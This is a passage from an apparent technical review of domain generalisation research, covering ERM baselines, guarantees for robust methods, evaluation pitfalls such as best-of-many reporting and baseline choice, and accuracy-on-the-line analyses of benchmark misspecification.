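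If a single classifier is best in every domain, pooling the domains loses nothing. Image benchmarks such as PACS seem close to this case, since a dog is labelled as a dog in both photographs and sketches. Metadata can still help a model that is too simple to represent the shared classifier. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one numerical input and two domains. Inputs lie between 0 and 2 in the first domain, where the label changes from negative to positive at 1, and between 4 and 6 in the second, where it changes at 5. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it must get half of one domain wrong, but with metadata it can use a different threshold in each domain.

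They offer this to explain why ERM is hard to beat on standard benchmarks, but the explanation is only partial. It shows why domain information adds nothing, but not that ERM will find the shared classifier from a few training domains. In every easy task that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, some classifier is perfect in all domains, and ERM can still miss it.

Colored MNIST is a case of posterior drift because the relationship between colour and label is reversed in the test domain. A model that reversed its colour rule there could reach 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for the shape rule that IRM aims for, but it would need metadata that revealed the reversal.

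Zhu and colleagues tested domain-informed ERM on two language tasks and on PACS. For PACS, they froze the pretrained image network and trained only a linear classifier. DINOv2, like CLIP, is a pretrained image model.

| Task | Metadata | ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment ratings | Annotator's profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Amazon reviews, average accuracy | 20 other reviews by the same customer | 72.2 | 73.4 |
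| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile customer | The same | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| PACS, small CLIP | Description of the style | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| PACS, large CLIP | The same | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| PACS, small DINOv2 | The same | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| PACS, large DINOv2 | The same | 96.1 | 96.3 |

The sentiment task had the most drift, with annotators disagreeing on about 40% of labels. IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO scored between 48.1% and 49.1%, no better than ERM, as expected of methods that take only the sentence as input. D3G, an earlier method that also uses metadata, scored 54.2%.

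The 90.5% is surprisingly high for a five-point rating of other people's opinions. The profile has twelve fields, including age, income, region and politics, which together may come close to identifying a person. Zhu and colleagues state that the customers in the Amazon test set were new, but do not say whether the annotators were. Some of the gain may come from recognising individuals rather than from patterns that apply to new people. The gain also depends on the classifier. On frozen features from one language model, metadata added 0.6 points to a linear classifier and 23.4 points to a small neural network. A linear classifier can only add a fixed adjustment for each profile, so it cannot learn that two kinds of people read the same words differently.

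The Amazon result is more modest but easier to trust. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points, about as much as ERM's own results varied (1.1 points). On PACS the gains were small, and in the CLIP and DINOv2 families they shrank as the models grew, in line with the theory. A medium-sized model from the newer DINOv3 family was an exception, with the largest gain, from 91.3% to 94.0%.

### When do robust methods have better guarantees?

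In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (August 2026) derived guarantees under shift that they describe as more favourable for robust methods than for ERM. They assume one source distribution, one target distribution, bounded data, and a bounded loss that changes by at most $L$ for each unit an example moves. The Wasserstein distance $d$ between the two distributions is the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn one into the other.

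They study two robust methods. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a distance $r$ of the training data. Robust satisficing allows a training loss up to $\epsilon$ above the minimum so that it can minimise $k$, the rate at which the loss can rise as the data shift. Apart from sampling error and a term shared by ERM and both robust methods, the bounds on excess loss in the target domain are as follows.

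| Method | Effect of the shift | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L \times d$ | None |
| DRO | $L \times$ the part of the distance not covered by $r$ | Grows with $r$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k \times d$, where $k \le L$ | $\epsilon$ |

The robust methods have a smaller shift term, but their overall guarantee is better only if this reduction exceeds what they add to the rest of the bound. In Li, Mao and colleagues' own worked example, a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 has loss $|1 - xz|$, where $z$ is always 1 in the source and always $a$ in the target. ERM chooses $x = 1$. For any $r$ below 1, DRO also chooses $x = 1$, and its bound is the larger of $|a - 1|$ and $r$, so it is never better than ERM's bound of $|a - 1|$. Robust satisficing with $\epsilon = 0.6$ chooses $x = 0.4$, which has a lower loss than ERM's choice when $a = 3$ (0.2 against 2) but a higher one when $a = 0.5$ (0.8 against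 0.5).

Simulations of a shop that must stock two products before knowing demand gave similarly mixed results. When the methods were given the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO did better than ERM overall and robust satisficing did worse. Running out of product 2 cost more, so the robust methods ordered more of it. If demand rose mainly for product 1, both could do worse than ERM, especially when they were set for too large a shift. Li, Mao and colleagues had to restrict DRO to shifts in average demand, because with unrestricted shifts it reduces to ERM on this problem. They acknowledge that reliable learning is generally impossible if nothing is known about the shift.

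These guarantees do not contradict the results in ERM's favour, because they rest on different assumptions.

| Result | Assumption about the new data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Gouk and Hospedales | New domains are random draws from the same distribution as the training domains | With many domains, ERM comes close to the best model in its class |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, in the worst case | Every method needs many domains |
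| Rosenfeld and colleagues | An adversary combines fixed domains over many rounds, and the loss is strongly convex | No method has a better guarantee on regret than ERM or its noisy variant |
| Li and Zhang | Some features are stable, and the training domains expose all the others | An invariance method has a lower worst-case risk than ERM |
| Zhu and colleagues | Domains are random draws, and metadata carry information about them | An informed model does better if the best label varies with the domain |
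| Li, Mao and colleagues | The user knows the size or direction of the shift from a single source | Robust methods can have better guarantees than ERM |

Three or four training domains are too few to check most of these assumptions. One exception is the assumption that metadata help, which a user can test on held-out domains.

### Does the classic bound explain ERM's results?

Feature alignment is based on a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, in which a model's error on the target domain is at most the sum of its error on the source domain, the divergence between the two domains, and the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on both. If this bound explained performance in practice, the ERM models that do well in new domains should be those whose features make the domains hard to tell apart.

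*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) tested this on about 12,000 ERM models, trained on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS with many hyperparameter settings. The best joint error was usually small, as the theory requires. But the divergence was large, so the bound was often far above the actual error. Many models did well in a new domain even though a classifier could easily tell that domain's features from those of the training domains.

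For example, suppose the features are points on a page, with the training domain on the left and the new domain on the right. A vertical line separates the domains perfectly, so the divergence is as large as it can be. If a single horizontal line separates the classes on both sides, a classifier that learns this line on the left still works on the right.

A loose bound could still rank models correctly, so Vedantam and colleagues also computed rank correlations with the error in the new domain. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

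| Predictor of error in the new domain | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Bound for several training domains, complete | 0.50 |
| The same, without the best joint error | 0.14 |
| Error on held-out data from the training domains | 0.71 |
| Uncertainty of the model's predictions in the new domain | 0.73 |

Computing the best joint error requires labels from the new domain, which a user would not have. Without that term, the bound ranked models far worse than validation error did. The entropy of the models' predictions on unlabelled data, a measure of uncertainty, had a slightly higher correlation than validation error, but only because of Rotated MNIST. Validation error was the better predictor on VLCS and PACS.

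This weakens the case for alignment, since ERM models could do well without matching features. But Vedantam and colleagues trained only ERM models, so their results do not show that forcing features to match is harmful. Validation error also left much unexplained, as models with the same accuracy on the training domains often had very different accuracy on a new one.

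## How can pretraining, tuning and model selection create an apparent gain?

A method can appear to beat ERM because its inventors reported the luckiest of many scores, because it preserves more of what the backbone learned in pretraining, or because it was compared with an ERM score from a weaker set-up. Each can add a point or more to the apparent gain, about as much as many papers claim for a new training objective. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still take ERM's scores from earlier work, so readers cannot tell how much of the reported gain comes from the method.

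### Reporting the best of many scores

Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of a new method, and chance gives each test score a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 0.9 points too high on average, because the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the researcher runs ERM only once, the new method will appear about 0.9 points better on average, even if the two methods are equally good. The bias is about 0.6 points with five settings and 1.25 with 100.

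*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that choose and tune models automatically, approximates this bias by

$$\tau\sqrt{2\ln K}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise that differs between them. For the 20 settings above, the formula gives 1.2 points instead of 0.9, since it is accurate only for large $K$. Noise that all candidates share does not count. If the test images happen to be easy, every setting scores higher, but the choice between settings stays the same. One of the tools, Orcetra, led the better of two rivals by a median of 0.10 points over 382 datasets, roughly a tenth of the upper bound on the bias.

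A leaderboard can produce the same bias even if nobody uses the test data to develop their method. If 20 research groups each publish a method that is exactly as good as ERM, the top score will again be about 0.9 points above ERM's true accuracy. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) makes the general point that the best observed score is a biased estimate of the best classifier's true performance.

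Selecting by validation accuracy removes the bias if luck on the validation data is unrelated to luck on the test data. According to *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), this is close to picking at random when validation and test scores are barely correlated. But when settings differ in quality, as they usually do, more trials find a model that really is better.

Suppose a third of a method's settings give 60% accuracy, a third 65% and a third 70%, and validation accuracy ranks them correctly. One random trial gives 65.0% on average, while the best of five gives 69.3%. A paper that tuned its own method with five trials and ERM with one would report an average gain of 4.3 points even if the two methods were identical. *Show Your Work* (2019) estimates the expected best validation score for each number of trials, so that readers can compare methods at the same budget.

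### Choosing settings for one test domain or several

Oracle selection picks settings by their accuracy in the test domain, so it can benefit from this kind of luck. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much accuracy it adds on DomainNet and NICO++. Each dataset has six domains, and they trained on three and tested on the other three. They compared the setting with the best validation accuracy to the one with the best test accuracy, choosing the latter for one, two or all three test domains at a time. The table shows the advantage of oracle selection in percentage points.

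| Test domains | One at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. The average of two independent scores varies less than a single score, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the advantage of picking the best one should fall by 29% with two domains and by 42% with three. The first three rows are close to these figures, but the advantage in the last row falls faster. Settings that truly suited each domain best would produce the same pattern, so the experiment cannot separate luck from tuning to one domain.

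Yu and colleagues point out that DomainBed's standard procedure does not fully prevent test data from influencing model selection. Researchers can narrow the search ranges after seeing test results, then follow the rules by selecting on validation accuracy within those ranges.

### Does ImageNet already cover the test domain?

Yu and colleagues also asked how much of the accuracy in a new domain comes from DomainBed's backbone, which was pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They used ERM to train either the whole network or only its last layer on the training domains. Training only the last layer leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

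They also tried MoCo, which pretrains a network on unlabelled images by teaching it to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair. The table shows average accuracy on Office-Home, in per cent. ViT-B/16 is a transformer for images.

| Network | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet with labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
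| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, no labels | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3, no labels | 61.0 | 68.0 |

With labelled pretraining, a ResNet-50 gained 2.4 points from training less of the network. In the published version of DomainBed, CORAL beat ERM by 2.2 points on the same dataset. A method could therefore match CORAL's gain by changing the pretrained features less, without learning anything about what the domains have in common.

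Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information, because ImageNet contains labelled photographs that resemble some of the test domains. A test domain's similarity to ImageNet does seem to affect the results. On PACS, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy on photographs, slightly above the 97.4% from training the whole network. On sketches, which look least like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the whole network. In four test domains of photographs or art, accuracy rose as they froze more of the network's layers.

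"Leak" is a strong word for this, since nobody gave the network the test images or their labels. Yu and colleagues also mention another explanation, based on theoretical work by Kumar and colleagues: training the whole network can distort features that were already good. If so, the fine-tuning method is at fault, and the benchmark has correctly revealed the problem. The MoCo results fit both explanations, because pretraining without labels gives the last layer features that are less useful, which also leaves fine-tuning with less to distort.

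The distinction matters less to someone who just wants an accurate model. Even when the whole network was trained, a ResNet-50 scored 8.2 points higher with labelled pretraining than with MoCo-v2. Yu and colleagues agree that such a user should choose the strongest pretrained weights available, but they object to using the same scores as evidence of what a method learns from the training domains.

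### How the rankings changed

Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods using MoCo pretraining. They used two test domains at a time on DomainNet and NICO++. The table shows six of the methods, with their average accuracy over five datasets and their rank among the ten. SWAD averages the model's parameters over part of training, and Fishr penalises differences between the domains' gradients.

| Method | Old: ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | New: ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | New: ViT-B/16, MoCo-v3 |
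|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1st) | 69.0 (1st) | 73.8 (1st) |
| CORAL | 70.9 (2nd) | 67.8 (3rd) | 71.9 (3rd) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3rd) | 65.4 (8th) | 71.8 (6th) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4th) | 65.2 (9th) | 71.2 (9th) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6th) | 65.7 (6th) | 71.8 (5th) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7th) | 67.9 (2nd) | 72.0 (2nd) |

ERM stayed near the middle of the rankings while several other methods moved above or below it. Fishr and SagNet beat ERM on the old leaderboard but not on either new one, while RSC trailed ERM on the old leaderboard and beat it on the new ones. But with the transformer, only 0.8 points separate second place from ninth, so the ranks mean little. With MoCo-v2, RSC and CORAL lead ERM by about two points, more than CORAL's 1.3-point lead on the old leaderboard. About half of CORAL's new lead comes from Office-Home, where it scored 62.6% and ERM scored 57.3%.

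The leaderboards differ in more than pretraining. The old one consists of published scores from several sources. For the new ones, Yu and colleagues reran every method with ten search trials, a different learning-rate schedule and, on the two largest datasets, fewer training domains. Any of these differences could have changed how the methods ranked.

They also argue that MoCo better shows how methods compare without any pretraining. The methods' ranks with MoCo correlated at 0.58 and 0.60 with their ranks when trained from scratch, compared with 0.26 for the old leaderboard. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

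### Images the backbone already understood

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, studied the same problem one image at a time, using a version of CLIP pretrained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors, and its pretraining moves each image's vector $f_I(I)$ towards the vector $f_T(T)$ of its caption. The alignment score of a test image is the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a caption containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog":

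$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Teterwak and colleagues computed this score before any training on the benchmark. They dropped images that scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, where the label often appeared as text in the picture. They split the rest at 0.21, roughly where trained models' accuracy began to rise. They acknowledge that this cut-off is somewhat subjective.

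The two parts are called "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the alignment score measures how well CLIP had learned to match an image to its label, not whether CLIP had seen the image. The pretraining data did contain exact copies of some test images, but having a similar image there predicted accuracy less well than the alignment score did. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for test images with a close match in the pretraining data and 95.6% for the others.

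The next table gives average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, and MPA averages parameters during training. CLIPood averages its parameters with those of the pretrained CLIP model and uses the text of the labels in its loss. All three date from 2022 or 2023.

| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
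| CLIP without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Model also trained on the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CLIPood scored 12.6 points higher than ERM across all images, but only 6.6 points higher than the original CLIP, because ERM had made CLIP 6.0 points worse. The older CORAL did slightly worse than ERM on both well-aligned and poorly aligned images. CLIPood, the newest method in the table, slightly outperformed MIRO with MPA on well-aligned images but not on poorly aligned ones.

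All methods score far lower on poorly aligned images, which supports Teterwak and colleagues' conclusion that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features. But that conclusion is too strong for CLIPood. Compared with CLIP without further training, it gained 9.0 points on poorly aligned images and only 5.7 on well-aligned ones. In PACS, too, CLIPood helped more on poorly aligned images, where it corrected 62 of CLIP's mistakes and introduced 15 new ones, although 98 of the original mistakes remained. On well-aligned images, it corrected 70 and introduced 179.

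Some of the errors on poorly aligned images come from wrong labels. In samples of images with scores between 0.15 and 0.20, 23% of the labels were wrong on Terra Incognita, 12% on Office-Home and 11% on DomainNet. Terra Incognita accounts for most of the remaining gap to a model trained on the test domain. On its poorly aligned images, CLIPood scored 19.9% and that model scored 83.2%. On the other four datasets, the gap averages 7.6 points.

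The study did not tune the methods equally either. Each robustness method ran with the settings its inventors recommended, while ERM ran with a single default learning rate. Since ERM scored lower than CLIP had before fine-tuning, that rate may have been too high for this backbone, and a lower one might have prevented part of the drop.

### Which ERM did the new method beat?

Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, show that an apparent gain can depend on whether the baseline is rerun. Their method, HyperDG, rescales the features of each training domain by a learned number. It scored 68.5% on Office-Home, 2.0 points above the 66.5% that ERM scored in DomainBed. But when they ran ERM themselves with the newer ImageNet weights that HyperDG also used, ERM scored 70.2%, 1.7 points above HyperDG.

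HyperDG averaged 1.6 points below ERM across four datasets. Gupta and Sethi also ran its code with the new loss terms switched off and the scaling fixed, and this control trailed ERM by about the same amount. The deficit therefore seems to come from the surrounding code, which limits the size of the gradients and passes each domain through the network separately, affecting batch normalisation. Incidental differences like these could just as easily have produced a gain in another project.

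Three recent papers that report gains over ERM relied at least partly on earlier results.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proposes RC-ALIGN, which combines meta-learning with feature alignment within each class. RC-ALIGN averages 73.0% over four datasets, against 68.9% for ERM. According to the paper's appendix, every method, including the baselines, had a hyperparameter search of typically 20 to 50 trials. But the detailed tables credit the baseline results to earlier papers, and ERM's scores are those from DomainBed. The VLCS test of RC-ALIGN's separate parts also uses ERM's published 77.5% as its starting point. ERM may therefore have had only the 20 trials that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran, in which case RC-ALIGN could have had more than twice as many.

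In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) present DCCL, a method that pulls together the features of images that share a class but come from different domains. They took baseline scores from the original papers where they could, and considered 12 combinations of DCCL's two penalty weights. They write that all comparisons used the same data augmentation, but their appendix describes stronger colour changes for DCCL than earlier methods used.

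On Office-Home, DCCL scored 73.5% and ERM 67.6%. DCCL's code builds on SWAD, so removing all of DCCL's own parts left SWAD's score of 70.6%. SWAD accounts for 3.0 points of the 5.9-point gain over ERM. Stronger augmentation added another 0.5, leaving about 2.4 for the rest of the method.

In *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, Ballas and Diou (2025) propose GGA, which adds random noise to the parameters early in training and keeps changes that make the domains' gradients agree. It averages 66.3% over five datasets, compared with 63.9% for ERM. They copied the scores of most competing methods, and their ERM scores equal DomainBed's on three of the five datasets. For GGA, the noise starts at step 100 on VLCS and step 500 on Terra Incognita, and runs in two separate periods on PACS. They averaged GGA's results over five random seeds, which reduces the effect of luck in the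 final runs but not in the choice of a schedule for each dataset.

ERM's published averages over these five datasets differ by only about a point, too little to explain a four-point lead, so some of the gains are probably real. The choice of ERM score matters more on individual datasets. On DomainNet, ERM scores 40.9% in DomainBed but 44.0% in the table that Wei and colleagues use. One likely reason is that DomainBed stops after 5,000 steps, and Yu and colleagues found that the training loss had not converged by then. Yu and colleagues' own old leaderboard lists the 40.9% beside a SWAD score obtained with 15,000 steps.

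A comparison can be unfair even when the baseline is rerun, if the hyperparameter search favours one method. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) saves computation by keeping the learning rate, batch size and other standard training settings at their defaults, then tries three values for each of its method's two penalty weights. ERM has no such weights, so a search like this gives it nothing to tune. *Moment Alignment* is fairer in this respect because it gives every method the same search, though that search is small and may miss good settings for methods with many hyperparameters.

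*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a study of methods for treating groups of people equally, tuned every method separately on each dataset. The search covered the optimiser, the learning rate and each method's own settings. The benchmark took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

### The conditions of a fair comparison

Each of these conditions prevents a particular error:

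- Run ERM again with the same pretrained weights, augmentation and number of training steps. Otherwise the new method gets credit for a better backbone or longer training. Using ERM++ as the baseline makes the test harder.
- Give both methods the same number of search trials, and include the learning rate in both searches. This prevents better tuning from passing for a better objective. It also helps to report how often a method wins across all the settings tried, as *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* does.
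- Fix the search ranges and the selection rule before looking at any test results, so that nobody can report the luckiest of many scores.
- Use one setting for several test domains, which leaves less room for tuning to any one of them. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and uses the penalty weights it selected by validation accuracy on PACS for every dataset and network.
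- Test the pretrained model without further training, and again with only its last layer trained. A method that beats ERM but not these has merely avoided damaging the pretrained features. Pretraining without labels provides a further check on whether the gain depends on ImageNet's labels.
- Switch off the new parts inside the method's own code. This separates their effect from that of borrowed techniques such as SWAD and of incidental changes to training.
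- Repeat the whole procedure, including the search, and use enough datasets to tell a difference from chance. Gupta and Sethi's main test asks how often random signs on the dataset differences would give an average as extreme as the one observed. All four of their datasets favoured ERM, but with four datasets the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. This test needs at least six datasets to reach the usual 5% level.

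## Do the benchmarks contain the failures the methods are meant to fix?

Many benchmarks probably do not contain these failures, at least as researchers usually score them. Most robustness methods are meant to stop a model from relying on correlations that fail in new domains. If those correlations still hold in a benchmark's test domain, a model that relies on them scores well there, and a method that removes them loses accuracy. A fair comparison would then favour ERM without showing how the methods do when the correlations fail. Some benchmarks do contain the failure, and on those some of the methods beat ERM, but not all.

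### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the out-of-distribution accuracy of many models against their in-distribution accuracy. On many datasets, the points fell close to a rising line. This pattern, which researchers call accuracy on the line, held across different model architectures, hyperparameters, training times and amounts of training data.

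The line is straight on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose that the line for some dataset is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{out-of-distribution accuracy}) = 0.8\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) - 0.3$$

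Every model is less accurate on new data than on familiar data, but the model that is more accurate on familiar data is also more accurate on new data. A model with 84.1% accuracy on familiar data has 69.1% on new data, and a model with 97.7% has 90.3%.

The correlation was weaker on the tissue slides of Camelyon17 and for some artificial corruptions of photographs. On the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

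The pattern looked like support for ERM, which trains models for in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with ID accuracy, a model needs no other objective. A harmful shortcut should make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises, because the models that use it most would do better on familiar data and worse on new data. Almost nobody had reported this. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues therefore advised anyone who wanted robust models that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, a critique by Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), quotes this advice.

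Teney and colleagues also summarise Mania and Sra's explanation of the line, which assumes that each example is about as likely to occur in one distribution as in the other, and that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. A harmful shortcut would break the second assumption. For example, a weak model that never learned about backgrounds may recognise a cow on a beach, while a stronger model that did calls it a camel.

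### How far must a shortcut weaken before it hurts?

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled training images, while shape agrees with it for 75% of the images in every domain. Let $q$ be the share of test images where colour agrees with the label, and consider a model that follows colour on a random share $w$ of images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies are

$$\text{in-distribution} = 0.75 + 0.10\,w, \qquad \text{out-of-distribution} = 0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,w$$

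If $q$ is above 0.75, both accuracies rise with $w$, so models that use colour more do better in both places.

| Colour agrees with the label in the test domain | Shape rule | Colour rule | Line across the mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | Rising |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | Flat |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | Falling |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | Falling steeply |

When colour's reliability drops from 85% to 80%, the shortcut is weaker, but a method that removed it perfectly would still score five points below ERM, so it would appear to fail even though it worked as intended.

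Real models combine features instead of choosing between them, so a test domain must differ even more from the training data to expose reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a stable feature and a spurious one each average +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with independent noise of variance 1. The best rule on the training data adds the two features and is right 92.1% of the time, while the stable feature alone is right 84.1% of the time. If the spurious feature averages $m$ for positive test examples and $-m$ for negative ones, the sum is right with probability $\Phi\big((1+m)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. At $m = 0.7$ that is 88.5%, still better than the stable feature alone. The sum does worse than the stable feature only when $m$ drops below 0.41, so the spurious link has to lose more than half its strength but does not have to reverse. A reversal to $m = -1$ would bring the sum down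 to 50%.

The training domains matter too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results with a fourth domain added to the three in Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, the standard methods' accuracy in the reversed domain stayed far below their accuracy elsewhere. Most of that gap disappeared when colour agreed only 20% of the time. The reason is again how reliable colour is in the pooled training data. When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the training data in the first case and 63% in the second, so it predicts the label better than shape does only in the first.

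### Misspecified benchmarks

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on spurious correlations. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on its test data, and well-specified if relying on the spurious ones lowers test accuracy. They show that a benchmark that meets their conditions should not have a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Such a correlation, known as accuracy on the line, therefore suggests that the benchmark is misspecified, although it had earlier seemed to favour ERM.

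They then checked datasets from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and most had accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), based on interviews with them, adds that they also found spurious correlations to be a concern in text, in the online comments of CivilComments. They list the few datasets that pass, and for new ones they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change hospital routines quickly enough to break correlations that would survive a move from one hospital to another. By their standard, the reversed domain of Colored MNIST is well-specified by construction, but its other two domains are not.

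The test works better for ruling benchmarks out than for approving them. A weak correlation may come from noise or from a shift so severe that no model performs well under it. A strong correlation can also be misleading if the models in the sample are too alike. Suppose every model relies equally on the same shortcut and they differ only in how well they recognise shapes. The models that recognise shapes better will then be more accurate in both domains, producing a strong correlation, even if the shortcut keeps them all far below the accuracy that a model without it would reach in the new domain.

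### Which models are in the plot?

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared models that were too similar, and so missed cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained with different random seeds. They froze each network's features and retrained its last layer with ten seeds, for one to ten epochs each, which gave 1,000 ERM models.

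Among models built on the same network, training for more epochs tended to raise accuracy in familiar hospitals and lower it in the new one. The effect was small, so another experiment trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty when two of them relied on the same features. These models covered a much wider range of accuracies. Among the weaker ones, accuracy rose in both places together. Beyond a certain point, accuracy in the new hospital fell as accuracy in the familiar ones kept rising.

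They then plotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one plot. The falling lines disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. Differences between the networks had hidden the trend within each.

Four of five further datasets also showed falling patterns. In one of the four, a model learns to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories and is then tested on abstracts from a later period. Another is Waterbirds, where out-of-distribution accuracy means worst-group accuracy. Its falling pattern is less surprising, since the dataset was designed to produce such a conflict. Teney and colleagues do not estimate how common falling patterns are in practice.

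This result applies directly to DomainBed, where training-domain validation keeps the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. When higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower accuracy in the new domain, this rule discards the models that do best there. A method that gives up some in-distribution accuracy for robustness is then unlikely to show its benefit.

Wrong labels in the training data can also cause a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with such labels. The line fell when the models fitted the wrong labels. It rose when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had fitted the noise, so the shift in colour alone did not determine the line's direction.

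The points need not form a line. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found in *Accuracy on the Curve* that when the data contain a spurious correlation, accuracies on different subpopulations form a moon shape, which a single correlation coefficient describes badly. Spurious correlations also cause problems for a method that predicts accuracy in a new domain without labels, using how often pairs of models agree there. Agreement was higher than accuracy, probably because the models make the same mistakes, so the method would predict too high an accuracy.

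### Two kinds of shift

Teney and colleagues arrange the patterns by the size of the shift.

| Pattern across models | Shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild | ImageNet to a newly collected copy of its test set |
| Vertical line or no clear trend | Larger | PACS sketches to photographs |
| Falling line | Larger still | Camelyon17 |
| Low horizontal line | Severe | DomainNet infographics to quick drawings |

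They call this order informal and suggest refining it with a distinction from OoD-Bench, a 2022 benchmark by Ye, Li and colleagues. In a diversity shift, the test domain has features that the training data lack, such as the bare outlines of sketches when the model was trained on photographs. In a correlation shift, the features are familiar but their link to the label changes, as happens with colour in Colored MNIST.

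A large diversity shift can make every method fail without specifically penalising reliance on a shortcut. IRM and VREx target correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label varies between domains. The domains in PACS and DomainNet differ mostly in image style, while an elephant keeps its shape and its label. A tie with ERM on these datasets is therefore weak evidence about how well IRM handles a shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses. It is better evidence about CORAL and DANN, which are meant to learn features that match despite changes in style.

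### Failures hidden in the average

A test set can contain both kinds of example, some where a shortcut helps and some where it hurts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets of the second kind. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with more than 35 architectures, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, gives every test example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

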